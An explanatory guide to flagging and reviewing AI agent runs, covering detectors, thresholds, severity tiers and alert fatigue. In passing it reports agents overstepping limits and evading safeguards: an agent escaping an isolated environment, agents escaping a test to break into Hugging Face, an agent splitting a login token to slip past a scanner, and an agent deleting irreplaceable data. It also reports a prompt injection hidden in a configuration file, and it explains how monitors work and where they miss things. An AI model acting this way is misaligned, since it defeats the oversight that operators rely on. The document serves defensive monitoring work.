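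Agents judge their own success better once they have finished looking for an answer and report whether they found it. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five open-weight models on hard research questions, most of which required long web searches. Confidence at the last step separated successful runs from failed ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. A rule that flagged runs with final confidence below 90% caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the runs it flagged had failed. Failures made up 62% of all runs, so the rule's precision would be far lower for agents that rarely fail. Agreement between eight complete runs usually ranked answers slightly less well than stated confidence, which needs only one run.

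These agents judged their work much better than the ones that inspected patches, probably because an agent can often detect that a search has turned up nothing, whereas a model that can't run a patch can mistake a wrong one for a correct one.

Halfway through a research run, stated confidence was much less useful, with an AUROC of about 0.60. Li and colleagues suggest this is because agents keep changing direction. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one abandoned line of search, and the average run had 8.5. Low confidence at step 10 may concern an idea that the agent drops at step 11. The halfway AUROC was higher for command-line work, between 0.66 and 0.78. An agent can't change direction as freely in that work because its earlier commands have already altered the files.

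A change in an agent's confidence during a run is weak evidence for interrupting it. Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude's confidence estimates fell during 97% of runs, but by similar amounts whether the run succeeded or failed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that several models instead became more overconfident as they worked.

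Training can make an agent's stated confidence more accurate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small agent for stating a confidence that matched the outcome of its run. Calibration error in a simulated household fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. From its first step, the trained agent could tell which tasks it would probably fail, but it was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Its flags would therefore direct a reviewer to the hard tasks, but not necessarily to the runs that failed.

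### How TraceAegis learns what is normal

A detector can look for surprising actions without asking the agent anything. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes one that learns from the tool calls in normal runs. It needs only the inputs, outputs and order of the calls, which a company can record at the gateway between its agents and their tools.

One example is a clinic agent that calls a tool to list valid symptom keywords, calls another to recommend departments, and then asks each recommended department for a checklist for the patient. TraceAegis learns the normal pattern in four steps.

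1. It arranges the tools in levels according to when they appear. The keyword tool is on level 1 and the recommendation tool on level 2. Some runs call orthopaedics before psychiatry and others do the reverse, so both departments go on level 3.
2. It splits each run into units that pass through the levels in order. A run that involved both departments becomes two units, one ending in orthopaedics and the other in psychiatry.
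3. A language model turns each unit into a rule, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics".
4. The model merges rules that use the same sequence of tools, giving "knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".

TraceAegis splits each new run in the same way and checks whether each unit has appeared before. If the agent called orthopaedics before looking up any symptoms, the run fails this structural check. If the order is familiar, a language model checks the contents against the rules. Sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would pass the structural check but fail this second check.

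Liu and colleagues built test data for the clinic agent and for an agent that handles purchase requests at a car manufacturer, with 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones for each. Half of the abnormal runs contained an unfamiliar sequence, such as a search for sensitive files. The other half followed a familiar sequence but contained a mismatch like the one with the foot pain. The table compares TraceAegis with the same language models judging runs on their own.

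| Test | Model | Precision alone | Recall alone | Precision with TraceAegis | Recall with TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 78% | 97% | 96% |
| Clinic | Gemma-3-27B | 59% | 76% | 72% | 93% |
| Purchasing | DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 76% | 93% | 93% |
| Purchasing | Gemma-3-27B | 98% | 35% | 77% | 71% |

In the purchasing test, TraceAegis caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences whichever model it used. It caught only 64 to 130 of the 150 mismatches in familiar sequences, depending on the model. When Liu and colleagues removed the levels, the language model had to write one rule for a whole run, and it mixed up the symptoms for different departments.

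The high precision figures apply to a test in which half the runs were abnormal. With that split, the best clinic result corresponds to ten false alarms among 300 normal runs, or 3.3%. The hypothetical fleet has 9,980 normal runs a day, so the same rates would produce about 330 false alarms alongside 19 real faults, and precision would fall from 97% to about 5%.

Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for security flaws in software. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 runs in which the company's own testers had disrupted the sequence of calls. In one attack, instructions hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had finished checking its findings. No single step looked malicious, so a filter that examined each step separately would probably have missed the attack. Liu and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for this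 trial.

The method suited all three agents because they followed a largely fixed workflow. A coding agent that rarely does two jobs in the same order would constantly produce unfamiliar sequences. TraceAegis also never drops a relationship it has learned between tools, so a faulty run among the "normal" examples could make the same fault look acceptable from then on. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) adds that TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each kind of work, which someone has to prepare.

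### Newer detectors

Some failures barely change the sequence of tool calls. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied one such failure, in which customer service agents stopped before finishing the job, raised no error and signed off politely. Their detector uses activations, the model's internal numbers as it prepares each step. It computes the average and spread of these numbers in successful runs, then measures how far each step of a new run lies from that average. The largest distance is the run's score.

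The detector had an AUROC of 0.79. Counting the steps in each run gave 0.72, because failing runs tend to be longer, so much of a detector's apparent skill may come from run length. A language model judge called 99% of the runs failures and ranked them no better than chance, though it was a fairly small model. The detector's AUROC fell to 0.62 when Naagarajan and Streif excluded failures that involved a tool error. They recommend using it to rank runs, not to replace review. It needs access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models don't have.

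*TrajAD* (2026) inserts an error at one step of a good agent run, lets the run continue, and trains a detector on the result. Because the position of each error is known, the detector can learn to identify the faulty step as well as flag the run. How well it detects mistakes that agents make on their own depends on how closely the inserted errors resemble them.

### Finding the faulty step

Identifying the step where an agent first went wrong would save a reviewer a lot of reading, but models aren't good at this yet. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in real agent runs, then asked six large models to find it. The software engineering runs averaged 28 steps and the command-line runs 33.

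| Result for the best of the six models | Software engineering | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Named the exact step | 27% | 32% |
| Came within three steps | 49% | 54% |

The six models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and newer models may do better. Within the group, larger models didn't do much better than smaller ones. Rahman and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on the human labels, and it located mistakes better than the large models did.

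Deciding whether a run had failed at all was easier, but each model tended toward one kind of error. On software engineering runs, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failures, but its precision of 61% implies that it also flagged more than half of the sound runs. Claude Opus 4.6 raised far fewer false alarms but missed about two-thirds of the failures. Two companies using different models as judges could therefore get very different numbers of flags for the same agents.

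High scores for locating mistakes can also be misleading. Naagarajan and Streif point out that the step labelled as decisive is often the last one. On their data, always choosing the last step was right between 67% and 96% of the time. They also replayed 596 failed runs to see whether any action had made success impossible, and found such an action in only 66 of them. In most of the other runs, the agent had given up, so there was no harmful step to find.

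An agent's first mistake tends to lead to others. In the software engineering runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, a step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. A flag late in a run may therefore mark the consequence of a mistake made several steps earlier. The last step is also a poor guide, since it looked correct in 84% of failed runs. It makes more sense for an interface to highlight a stretch of the trace than a single line.

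Models also locate faults better when they can read full traces, including the agents' inputs, and not just the agents' output. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites gains of up to 76.5% from this. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes another approach, AgentRx, in which a language model first writes down conditions that a correct run should meet. Software then checks each step against them, and a second model judges the resulting list of passes and failures, which is much shorter than the trace.

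### Five actions scored on all three signals

Suppose a customer service agent takes the five invented actions below. The software flags an action if the agent's stated confidence is below 70% or fewer than six of eight samples agree. It blocks actions with risk scores of 0.50 or more and flags those between 0.40 and 0.50 as borderline. It also flags any action with a surprisal of at least 8 bits, calculated from the agent's earlier runs.

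| Action | Stated confidence | Samples that agree | Risk score | Surprisal | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the address of one of two customers named M. Keller | 55% | 5 of 8 | 0.10 | 2 bits | Low confidence |
| Emails a customer's order history to an address given in a chat | 92% | 8 of 8 | 0.46 | 4 bits | Borderline |
| Exports the whole customer list while handling a refund | 94% | 8 of 8 | 0.30 | 11 bits | Surprising |
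| Looks up public holidays in Finland to estimate a delivery date | 96% | 8 of 8 | 0.02 | 10 bits | Surprising |
| Permanently deletes 300 customer records marked as duplicates | 97% | 8 of 8 | 0.15 | 1 bit | None |

The holiday lookup is harmless, but the agent makes such a call only once in a thousand, so it scores nearly as high as the export. Surprisal measures how rare an action is and doesn't measure the damage it could do.

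The deletion is the worst action in the table, and nothing flags it. A faulty import has marked 300 real customers as duplicates, and the agent deletes them during its nightly cleanup. Deletions make up half of its calls during that task, the rules allow it to delete duplicates, and it has no reason for doubt. Lowering the thresholds wouldn't solve the problem, because the software would have to flag nearly everything the agent does to catch a call that scores 1 bit.

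Real agents do similar things. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Weeks of computation were lost, but the benchmark still scored the run as solved.

### A separate rule for severity

The three signals are indirect signs that something may be wrong, but they don't measure how bad it would be, so the software also needs a rule based on an action's possible effects. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sorts actions by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead automatically. Medium-risk actions also go ahead, but the software notifies a person. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. The gateway applies the rule before the agent can act.

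| Action | Possible impact | Reversible? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change an address | One parcel goes astray | Yes, if the record keeps the old address | Notify |
| Email an order history | A stranger sees one customer's purchases | No | Approve |
| Export the customer list | A leak of every customer's details | Not once the file leaves the company | Approve |
| Look up holidays | None | Nothing to undo | Go ahead |
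| Delete 300 records | 300 customers lose their accounts | No | Approve |

The deletion now goes to a reviewer, while the holiday lookup can skip review. The rule works even though the agent is confident and the action is routine, because it doesn't depend on the agent's confidence or on how unusual the action is.

The severity rule should use facts about an action's effect, such as how many records a command will change and whether a backup exists. A list of dangerous commands isn't enough. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, none of which the task required, and a search for suspicious text patterns missed 77% of them. Three-quarters of the unsafe actions were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent never acknowledged a risk.

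Taken literally, the rule would also require too many approvals. Nobody can unsend an email, so every payment reminder would have to wait for a person to approve it, and people who see many prompts tend to approve them all. It is often better to make the action reversible. If the company keeps deleted records in a bin for 30 days, the nightly clean-up can go ahead with a notification. Holding outgoing emails for ten minutes would have a similar effect.

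### Surprising compared with what?

Surprisal always measures an action against a record of what is normal. Suppose nobody stopped the export of the customer list, and the agent has been repeating it for a month.

| Baseline | Exports per 10,000 calls | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| This agent in the past month | 625 | 4 bits |
| Other refund agents | 5 | 11 bits |
| All agents, including those in marketing | 500 | 4.3 bits |

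Only the comparison with other refund agents still reveals the problem, because the exports are now part of the agent's own history and are normal for the marketing agents in the wider fleet. Conversely, an agent that takes on a legitimate new job will look unusual compared with its own past but ordinary compared with agents that already do that job. Showing both comparisons helps a reviewer tell these cases apart, though neither reveals a fault that every refund agent has.

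Entra ID Protection, a Microsoft security product, learns what each agent normally does from its past activity, then flags an agent that tries to access unfamiliar resources or signs in far more often than usual. This works well for sudden changes in behavior, such as those caused by a stolen login. The detections run after the event, so they can't stop the first unusual action.

A new agent has no history to compare its actions with. An action that has never occurred would have a probability of zero and an infinite surprisal, so programmers usually add one to the count of every possible action. With 17 possible actions, a never-seen action scores 10 bits after 1,000 recorded calls but less than 5 bits after ten. In the five-action example, the new agent couldn't trigger a surprise flag, even though the company knows least about it.

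Software can also use the run itself as the baseline. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares each step with the other steps in the same run and with the step that called it. This requires less history for each agent and highlights where a run starts to look odd. But if an agent misunderstood its instructions from the beginning, all its steps may look equally normal.

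### After a model update

A new model may do the same work in a different order or with different tools, so harmless actions can look surprising. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) warns that a reference set of successful runs can become stale as agents and tasks change, and that someone has to verify its runs. If the baseline instead updates automatically, the flags will soon stop, whether or not the new behaviour is sound.

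A detector can get worse even when the agent hasn't changed. Naagarajan and Streif tested one that compared the text of each run with the text of successful runs. When they switched the model that played the customer, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.55, which is close to guessing. The detector based on activations didn't get worse. A company whose customers start using AI assistants to write their messages could see a similar drop without changing its own agents.

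One safeguard is to replay saved requests through the old and new versions before the switch. *RADE* (2026) defines drift as the probability that the two versions choose different kinds of outcome for the same request, such as answering, declining, passing it to a person or authorising an action. If 35 of 500 saved requests change, drift is 7%, and a reviewer can inspect those 35, some of which may be improvements. The measure can't detect a change within one kind of outcome, so it would miss a new version that authorised the same refunds but for the wrong amounts. *RADE* therefore recommends checking correctness separately.

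It's safest to start a new baseline for each version and build it from runs that someone has checked. Until the baseline has enough runs, reviewers can rely more on the severity rule, because it doesn't depend on what the agent usually does.

### What a flag should tell the reviewer

A reviewer can't check a flag that is only a coloured dot or a score of 0.87. Entra ID Protection attaches a named reason to each flag, such as "Unfamiliar resource access", and the alerts in *Nautilus Compass* show the stored example that the prompt resembled. AWS recommends that approval requests include the action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the run's history. For the customer list export, a useful flag might contain the following.

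| Part of the flag | Example |
|---|---|
| Action | Step 14: exported the customer list, 41,000 rows |
| Reason | Surprising: 1 in 2,000 of this agent's calls over 90 days |
| Other comparison | Equally rare among other refund agents |
| What usually happens here | The agent issues the refund or replies to the customer |
| Severity | Private data; the file is still on the company's server |
| Where to look | Steps 11 to 14, including an email the agent read at step 13 |

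The reviewer can tell from the reason for a flag what kind of question to answer. If the address change is flagged for low confidence, the reviewer has to work out which M. Keller is the right one, and the two account records would show this. A borderline flag should quote the rule and show how close the action came to breaking it, since the reviewer has to decide what the rule means. Stated confidence needs a label such as "the agent said 94%; runs like this succeed 60% of the time", or the reviewer will probably read it as a probability.

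Reviewers should see the evidence before the agent's reasoning. In one case that Kaddour and colleagues describe, a model gave a programming task a 45% chance of success, and its reason for doubt was sound. A copy of the model that saw the finished patch judged it plausible and estimated the chance at 82%, but the patch failed. Reading a fluent justification first could mislead a person in the same way.

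Reviewers also need more than one way to close a flag. Microsoft offers "Confirm safe", which marks a false alarm and tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity, and "Dismiss", which is for activity that was unusual but harmless this time and should still be flagged in future. "Confirm safe" suits the holiday lookup. If a manager had authorised the export, the reviewer should choose "Dismiss", because "Confirm safe" could also stop the system from flagging the next export, which might not be authorised.

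## Setting flag thresholds and ordering the review queue

A detector scores every run, and the company has to decide how high the score must be before a person looks at the run. If the threshold is too low, reviewers get more flags than they have time for, and if it is too high, faulty runs go through unseen. Reviewers also need a sensible order for the flagged runs, because they may not finish the queue.

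### Three thresholds for one fleet

The hypothetical fleet completes 10,000 runs a day, of which 20 are faulty. Its two reviewers can open 100 runs a day. The table shows three settings of the same detector.

| Setting | Recall | False-alarm rate | Faulty runs flagged | Sound runs flagged | All flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 0.75% | 14 | 75 | 89 | 16% |
| Middle | 80% | 1% | 16 | 100 | 116 | 14% |
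| Loose | 90% | 5% | 18 | 499 | 517 | 3.5% |

Precision is low at every setting because faults are rare. If 2% of runs were faulty instead of 0.2%, the middle setting would flag 160 faulty runs and 98 sound ones, and its precision would be 62%.

Judging a detector by its error rates alone is what security researchers call the base-rate fallacy. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one security operations centre, a team that watches an organisation's network for attacks. Only about 0.01% of the centre's daily alerts were related to a real attack.

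The middle setting produces 116 flags, 16 more than the reviewers can open. If they opened 100 of them in no particular order, they would find about 14 faulty runs, the same number as with the strict setting, which would also leave 11 reviews for random audits of unflagged runs. With the loose setting, 100 reviews in no particular order would find only three or four of the 18 faulty runs that the detector had flagged.

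The threshold matters much less if reviewers start with the highest-scoring runs, because the top 89 are the same at all three settings. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) propose that security analysts work down a ranked list until they run out of time. They argue that a fixed threshold usually produces too many alerts or too few.

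The ranking considers how severe an alert is, how rare it is and how irregularly it occurs. It also counts how many alerts, and how many different kinds of alert, affect the same computer or user within a short time. For example, a crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each be harmless, but if all three occur on one computer in one day, malware could be sending data out.

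Across eight sets of alerts, this ranking had an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ranking by severity alone. Most of the alerts came from test environments, and the data included only one real company network.

Even at an AUROC of 0.92, an average of 8% of the sound items rank above a faulty one. In the hypothetical fleet, that would be about 800 sound runs, compared with 2,800 at an AUROC of 0.72. A useful cluster of faults at the top of the list may not show up in this average, so a company with 100 reviews a day should measure how many faults appear in the first 100 places.

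### Ranking by what a review can save

Ranking by the probability of a fault would put a likely $5 mistake ahead of an unlikely $50,000 one. A better rule estimates how much loss each minute of review prevents:

**Priority = probability of a fault × loss × chance that review prevents the loss ÷ review minutes**

Suppose one flagged run has a 2% risk of losing $50,000 and takes ten minutes to check. Another has a 50% risk of losing $400 and takes four minutes. If review is certain to prevent either loss, checking the first run saves an expected $1,000, or $100 a minute, and checking the second saves an expected $200, or $50 a minute. The reviewer should therefore check the $50,000 run first, even though it is less likely to cause a loss.

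Review can fail to prevent a loss. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, gives a typical chance of 1 in 10 that a plant operator fails to act correctly when needed, and 1 in 100 at best. Those operators are responding to alarms that have a known remedy, so a reviewer who has to find a mistake in a long trace will probably fail more often.

Timing affects this chance even more. In the table, the same $50,000 payment drops down the queue once the money has left the account.

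| Flagged action | Probability of a fault | Loss | Chance review prevents it | Minutes | Priority per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to a new supplier, not yet sent | 2% | $50,000 | 90% | 10 | $90 |
| Refund that the company can still cancel | 50% | $400 | 90% | 4 | $45 |
| Payment to a new supplier, sent yesterday | 2% | $50,000 | 20% | 10 | $20 |
| Change to a delivery address | 45% | $60 | 90% | 2 | $12 |

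The order depends heavily on small probabilities, which are hard to estimate. If the unsent payment had a 0.5% risk instead of 2%, its priority would fall to $22.50 and the refund would come first. A sample of 100 earlier payments would contain two faults on average at a 2% risk and usually one or none at 0.5%, so a company would need several hundred checked payments to tell the two risks apart.

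The size of the loss is also partly a judgment. Uetz and colleagues left the importance of particular computers and users out of their test because those ratings are largely subjective. A leaked medical record has no obvious dollar value, but a company that refuses to assign one still has to decide whether to check the leak before the refund.

The estimate should also include other runs that may share the fault. Finding a €400 refund error is worth far more than €400 if a new software version may have caused it.

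### Duplicate flags and severity tiers

If the invoice agent makes the same mistake for 300 companies, a reviewer needs only one queue entry, with the number 300 beside it. Software can group flags that have the same reason, task, tool and software version. In the company network that Uetz and colleagues studied, six rules in one security tool produced 15,060 alerts in a week.

Process plants call alarms that repeat needlessly "bad actors". IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance written with several industrial companies, recommends fixing bad actors first because a few of them often cause much of the alarm load. If 30 of the 116 flags in the middle setting came from one harmless change, grouping them into one entry would leave 87 entries, which the reviewers could finish in a day.

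However, one of those 30 could be a real fault that looks like the rest. Before closing a group, a reviewer should open the run with the largest possible loss and a few others chosen at random. Closing the group shouldn't close similar flags that arrive later.

Uetz and colleagues point out that a harmless misconfiguration tends to trigger one rule many times, while a multi-step attack is more likely to trigger several different rules. By the same reasoning, repetition alone is a poor reason to move a run up the queue, and a run with three different kinds of flag deserves attention sooner than a run with the same flag three times.

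A flag's severity tier determines how quickly someone must respond. The IChemE Safety Centre gives a target for plant alarms of about 80% low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If a plant has many more high-priority alarms than that, either it is grossly unsafe or someone has assigned the priorities wrongly. Applied to 100 agent flags a day, the target would put about five in the top tier.

Each tier needs its own response. For example, a top-tier flag could pause the run and call a reviewer at once, and a medium-tier flag could require a review the same day. Reviewers could take low-tier flags in order of priority per minute, as time allows. The weak result for severity alone in the security test suggests that tiers are too coarse to order the whole queue.

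### Deadlines and approvals

A review's deadline is the last moment when it can still prevent the loss. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* sets out the same principle for control rooms: every alarm should have a defined response, and operators should have enough time to carry it out before the situation gets worse. If a company holds outgoing emails for ten minutes and a review takes six, the reviewer must start within four minutes. The review of a deleted record can wait if the record stays in a bin for 30 days.

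The queue can show each item's priority and the latest time its review can start. Sorting by deadline alone would put a trivial email that is about to go out ahead of a large payment due in an hour.

A recent incident at OpenAI shows how quickly people can realistically step in. In September 2026, a model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later.

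Stopping a job adds a little more time. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI introduced in November that cuts off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Even when both systems work well, an agent could have almost 19 minutes to act, plus the time the person takes to decide, and deleting a database can take seconds.

Severe, irreversible actions should therefore wait for approval if they would finish before a reviewer could intervene. But the hypothetical fleet's reviewers work five hours a day, so an agent that asks for approval in the evening may have to wait until morning.

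The company also has to decide what happens when nobody answers. An irreversible action should not go ahead without an answer. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that pauses activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report. If Control Room itself fails, it also blocks every request for model output.

Approving actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up over several steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected a login token and blocked the attempt, so the agent split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran.

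OpenAI responded with a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it for the user to review. The first version was deliberately conservative, and the company has since tuned it to interrupt less often.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

OpenAI has published some of the few figures on how many alerts a very large fleet produces. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports on the system the company described in March. A monitor based on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the messages, reasoning and tool calls of OpenAI's internal coding agents. It reviews each session within 30 minutes after the session ends, assigns a severity level, and sends suspicious cases to people.

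In five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of which came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real run reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

That is six or seven moderate alerts a day, few enough for people to investigate properly. If there were 20 million runs, that would be one alert per 20,000. The hypothetical fleet would produce 40 faulty runs every two days and, at that alert rate, get one flag in the same period.

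OpenAI's monitor looks for agents that act against the user's intent or the company's rules, which doesn't include honest mistakes such as miscalculating a total. A company that wants to catch ordinary mistakes should expect many more flags than this monitor raises.

OpenAI also said the monitor had flagged every incident that employees reported separately, along with others they hadn't reported. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure recall. Suppose there were 200 incidents and employees reported 20. A monitor that flagged those 20 plus 30 others would match every report, yet its recall would be only 25%, and the other 150 incidents would appear in neither the employees' reports nor the monitor's flags.

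Employees report the incidents they notice, and those are probably easier for a monitor to detect too. The match is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the reports were a random sample of all incidents. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect.

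Which activity is monitored matters as much as the threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Diario TI reports that OpenAI hadn't switched on its misbehaviour monitors for those tests. When the company later replayed the incident with an improved system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, but OpenAI ran the replay itself and already understood the incident.

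The improved system, which OpenAI described on October 29, works in stages. Classifiers that use little compute examine the model's internal activity and flag anything suspicious, but they raise many false alarms. A language model then reads the flagged activity, and an investigating agent examines whatever still looks wrong. For sensitive work, a further check compares the trace with network logs before anyone gets an alert.

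The system also passes a random 5% of unflagged activity to the second layer to catch some of what the classifiers miss. Work by internal coding agents doesn't go through the classifiers, so the language model reviews all of it, according to NDTV Profit.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that monitoring covered all internal deployments that use tools. But false alarms still prevent the company from sending urgent alerts around the clock for everything. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can trigger a call at any hour. Other alerts are limited to working hours, and OpenAI has turned off urgent calls for internal coding agents. The October announcement gave no detection rates, so outsiders can't tell how many incidents the system misses.

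### What too many alarms do to people

Refineries and power stations have had this problem for decades, and their industry standards recommend limits on how many alarms one operator gets. The IChemE Safety Centre lists the main targets, drawn from the standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 and the guide EEMUA 191.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
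| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |

The average allows an operator about ten minutes to assess the problem, act and see the plant respond. An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. According to the guidance, operators who get too many alarms in normal operation stop believing them and get into the habit of ignoring them. In an emergency, operators are likely to give up on the alarms and look for the cause some other way.

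Many plants have missed these targets. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, a 2005 study of 37 operator consoles, found that about a third averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes and about a quarter averaged one to two, which leaves roughly 40% averaging more than two.

Ignored alarms have preceded serious accidents. In September 1998, explosions at an Australian gas plant killed two people and injured eight. HPOG's *Alarm handling* reports that the operators routinely ignored alarms, which numbered 300 to 400 a day. One incident set off 8,500 alarms.

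Staff at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before an explosion in 1994, according to HSE. Accidents like this have several causes, so we can't tell from them how much it would have helped to have fewer alarms.

The reviewers in the hypothetical fleet get a new flag every six minutes, or 1.7 per ten minutes, which is above the target for plant operators. The comparison is rough because a reviewer can usually finish one run before opening the next, while an operator has to deal with a plant that keeps changing. The IChemE Safety Centre says other industries need to adapt the figures.

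Security teams face far more alerts. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) reports that a typical company's security operations centre receives more than 17,000 a week, or about 100 an hour, and that over half are considered false. That share seems hard to reconcile with the centre where only 0.01% of alerts involved real attacks. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since an alert can correctly report a forbidden login that is unrelated to any attack.

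Ndichu and colleagues say that analysts cope by writing rules that suppress whole classes of alert, skimming the list by severity, and relying too much on the scores their tools provide. An attacker who knows these habits can exploit them.

Srikumar and Nguyen add that 71% of security analysts report burnout, though alerts are probably not the only cause. Most of the evidence that frequent false alarms worsen analysts' decisions is self-reported. Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code measured a decline more directly, finding that testers refused fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts.

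### Raising thresholds or keeping them low

Supporters of high thresholds want to protect reviewers' attention. If the two reviewers opened all 517 flags in the loose setting, they would have 70 seconds for each. Suppose they recognise 90% of faulty runs when they have six minutes for each. With the strict setting, they would find about 13 of the 14 flagged faults. To find as many with the loose setting, they would have to recognise 70% of its 18 flagged faults at 70 seconds each. A company can test whether its reviewers reach that rate by timing them on runs with known faults.

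One experiment suggests that false alarms do less harm than how quickly alarms arrive. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton et al. varied the ratio of alarms that mattered to those that didn't (2%, 6% or 10%) and how fast they appeared (one every 1, 4 or 8 seconds). The ratio did not affect how well people detected the important alarms, but the speed did. The study therefore recommends defining and presenting alarms better rather than trying to block them.

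This supports low thresholds only if reviewers have time for the extra flags, since more flags in a working day mean less time for each. Reviewers may also tire of false alarms in a way the experiment couldn't detect, because recognising a short alarm message is much easier than finding a mistake in a trace.

Supporters of low thresholds worry about missed faults. The strict setting misses six faulty runs a day and the loose one misses two. To catch the other four, reviewers would have to open 428 more flags a day. At six minutes each, that would take about 43 hours, or nearly 11 hours per extra fault, and the company would need eight or nine more reviewers.

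At $60 an hour, each extra fault would cost about $640 to find. That is worth paying if the average fault costs $50,000, but not if it costs $400. Supporters of low thresholds therefore need to show that the extra faults are expensive and that reviewers will have time to examine the extra flags. Supporters of high thresholds need to show how much the missed faults cost, which they can't learn from the flagged runs.

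A company doesn't need the same threshold for every action, though. If a reviewer's time costs $1 a minute, the ranking rule justifies spending ten minutes on the unsent $50,000 payment if its risk is above about 0.02%, and four minutes on the $400 refund if its risk is above about 1.1%. A company with too few reviewers would have to raise both thresholds, but the payment's would still be far below the refund's.

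Not every flag has to go to a person. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines for training frontier models, published in September 2026, call for live monitoring with high recall. The guidelines also propose urgent alerts that call someone and pause the run automatically. Screening in layers can combine high recall with a manageable number of alerts.

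Suppose the hypothetical fleet's detector uses the loose setting, and a second model reads the 517 flagged runs. If it forwards 85% of the faulty runs and 10% of the sound ones, the reviewers get about 15 faulty runs and 50 sound ones. They can open all 65, about a quarter of which are faulty, and still have time for 35 random audits. Recall across both stages would be about 77%, higher than with the strict setting.

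Layered checks can also reduce computing. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computing needed for one set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more intensive one only on what the first flagged. But the second model can't catch faults that the first doesn't flag, and it has to judge the difficult runs well. If both models wrongly flag the same harmless actions, most of the false alarms will still reach the reviewers.

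Whatever the threshold, reviewers tend to add exceptions for flags that repeatedly prove harmless. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) concludes that such exceptions accumulate and persist in the rules security teams use to detect attacks. An exception that was sensible for one version of an agent may hide a real fault in the next. Control room operators can "shelve" a troublesome alarm for a limited time before it comes back. Exceptions for agents could expire in the same way, after a month or at the next model update, so that someone has to decide whether each one still makes sense.

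## Reviewing a flagged run from summary to evidence

Reviewers of a flagged run receive a summary, a reason for the flag and links into the trace, and have about six minutes to decide whether the agent did its job. The order in which they read these matters because people who have already seen a confident answer find it harder to judge the work independently.

### A review in five steps

In the invoice run, software would probably flag the three reminders that the mail server refused. A reviewer who corrects those addresses and closes the run will miss a larger fault: the agent never opened the second page of results, which listed 18 customers. The procedure below gives the reviewer several chances to find it.

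| Step | What the reviewer does | In the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Restate the task | Reads the instruction, not the summary, and lists what it required | Every customer with an invoice over 30 days late gets a reminder |
| 2. Predict | Writes down what a sound result would show | As many customers on the agent's list as overdue invoices in the billing system |
| 3. Open the evidence | Goes to the trace for the riskiest claim | "Found 50 overdue invoices" rests on a page that reads "1–50 of 68" |
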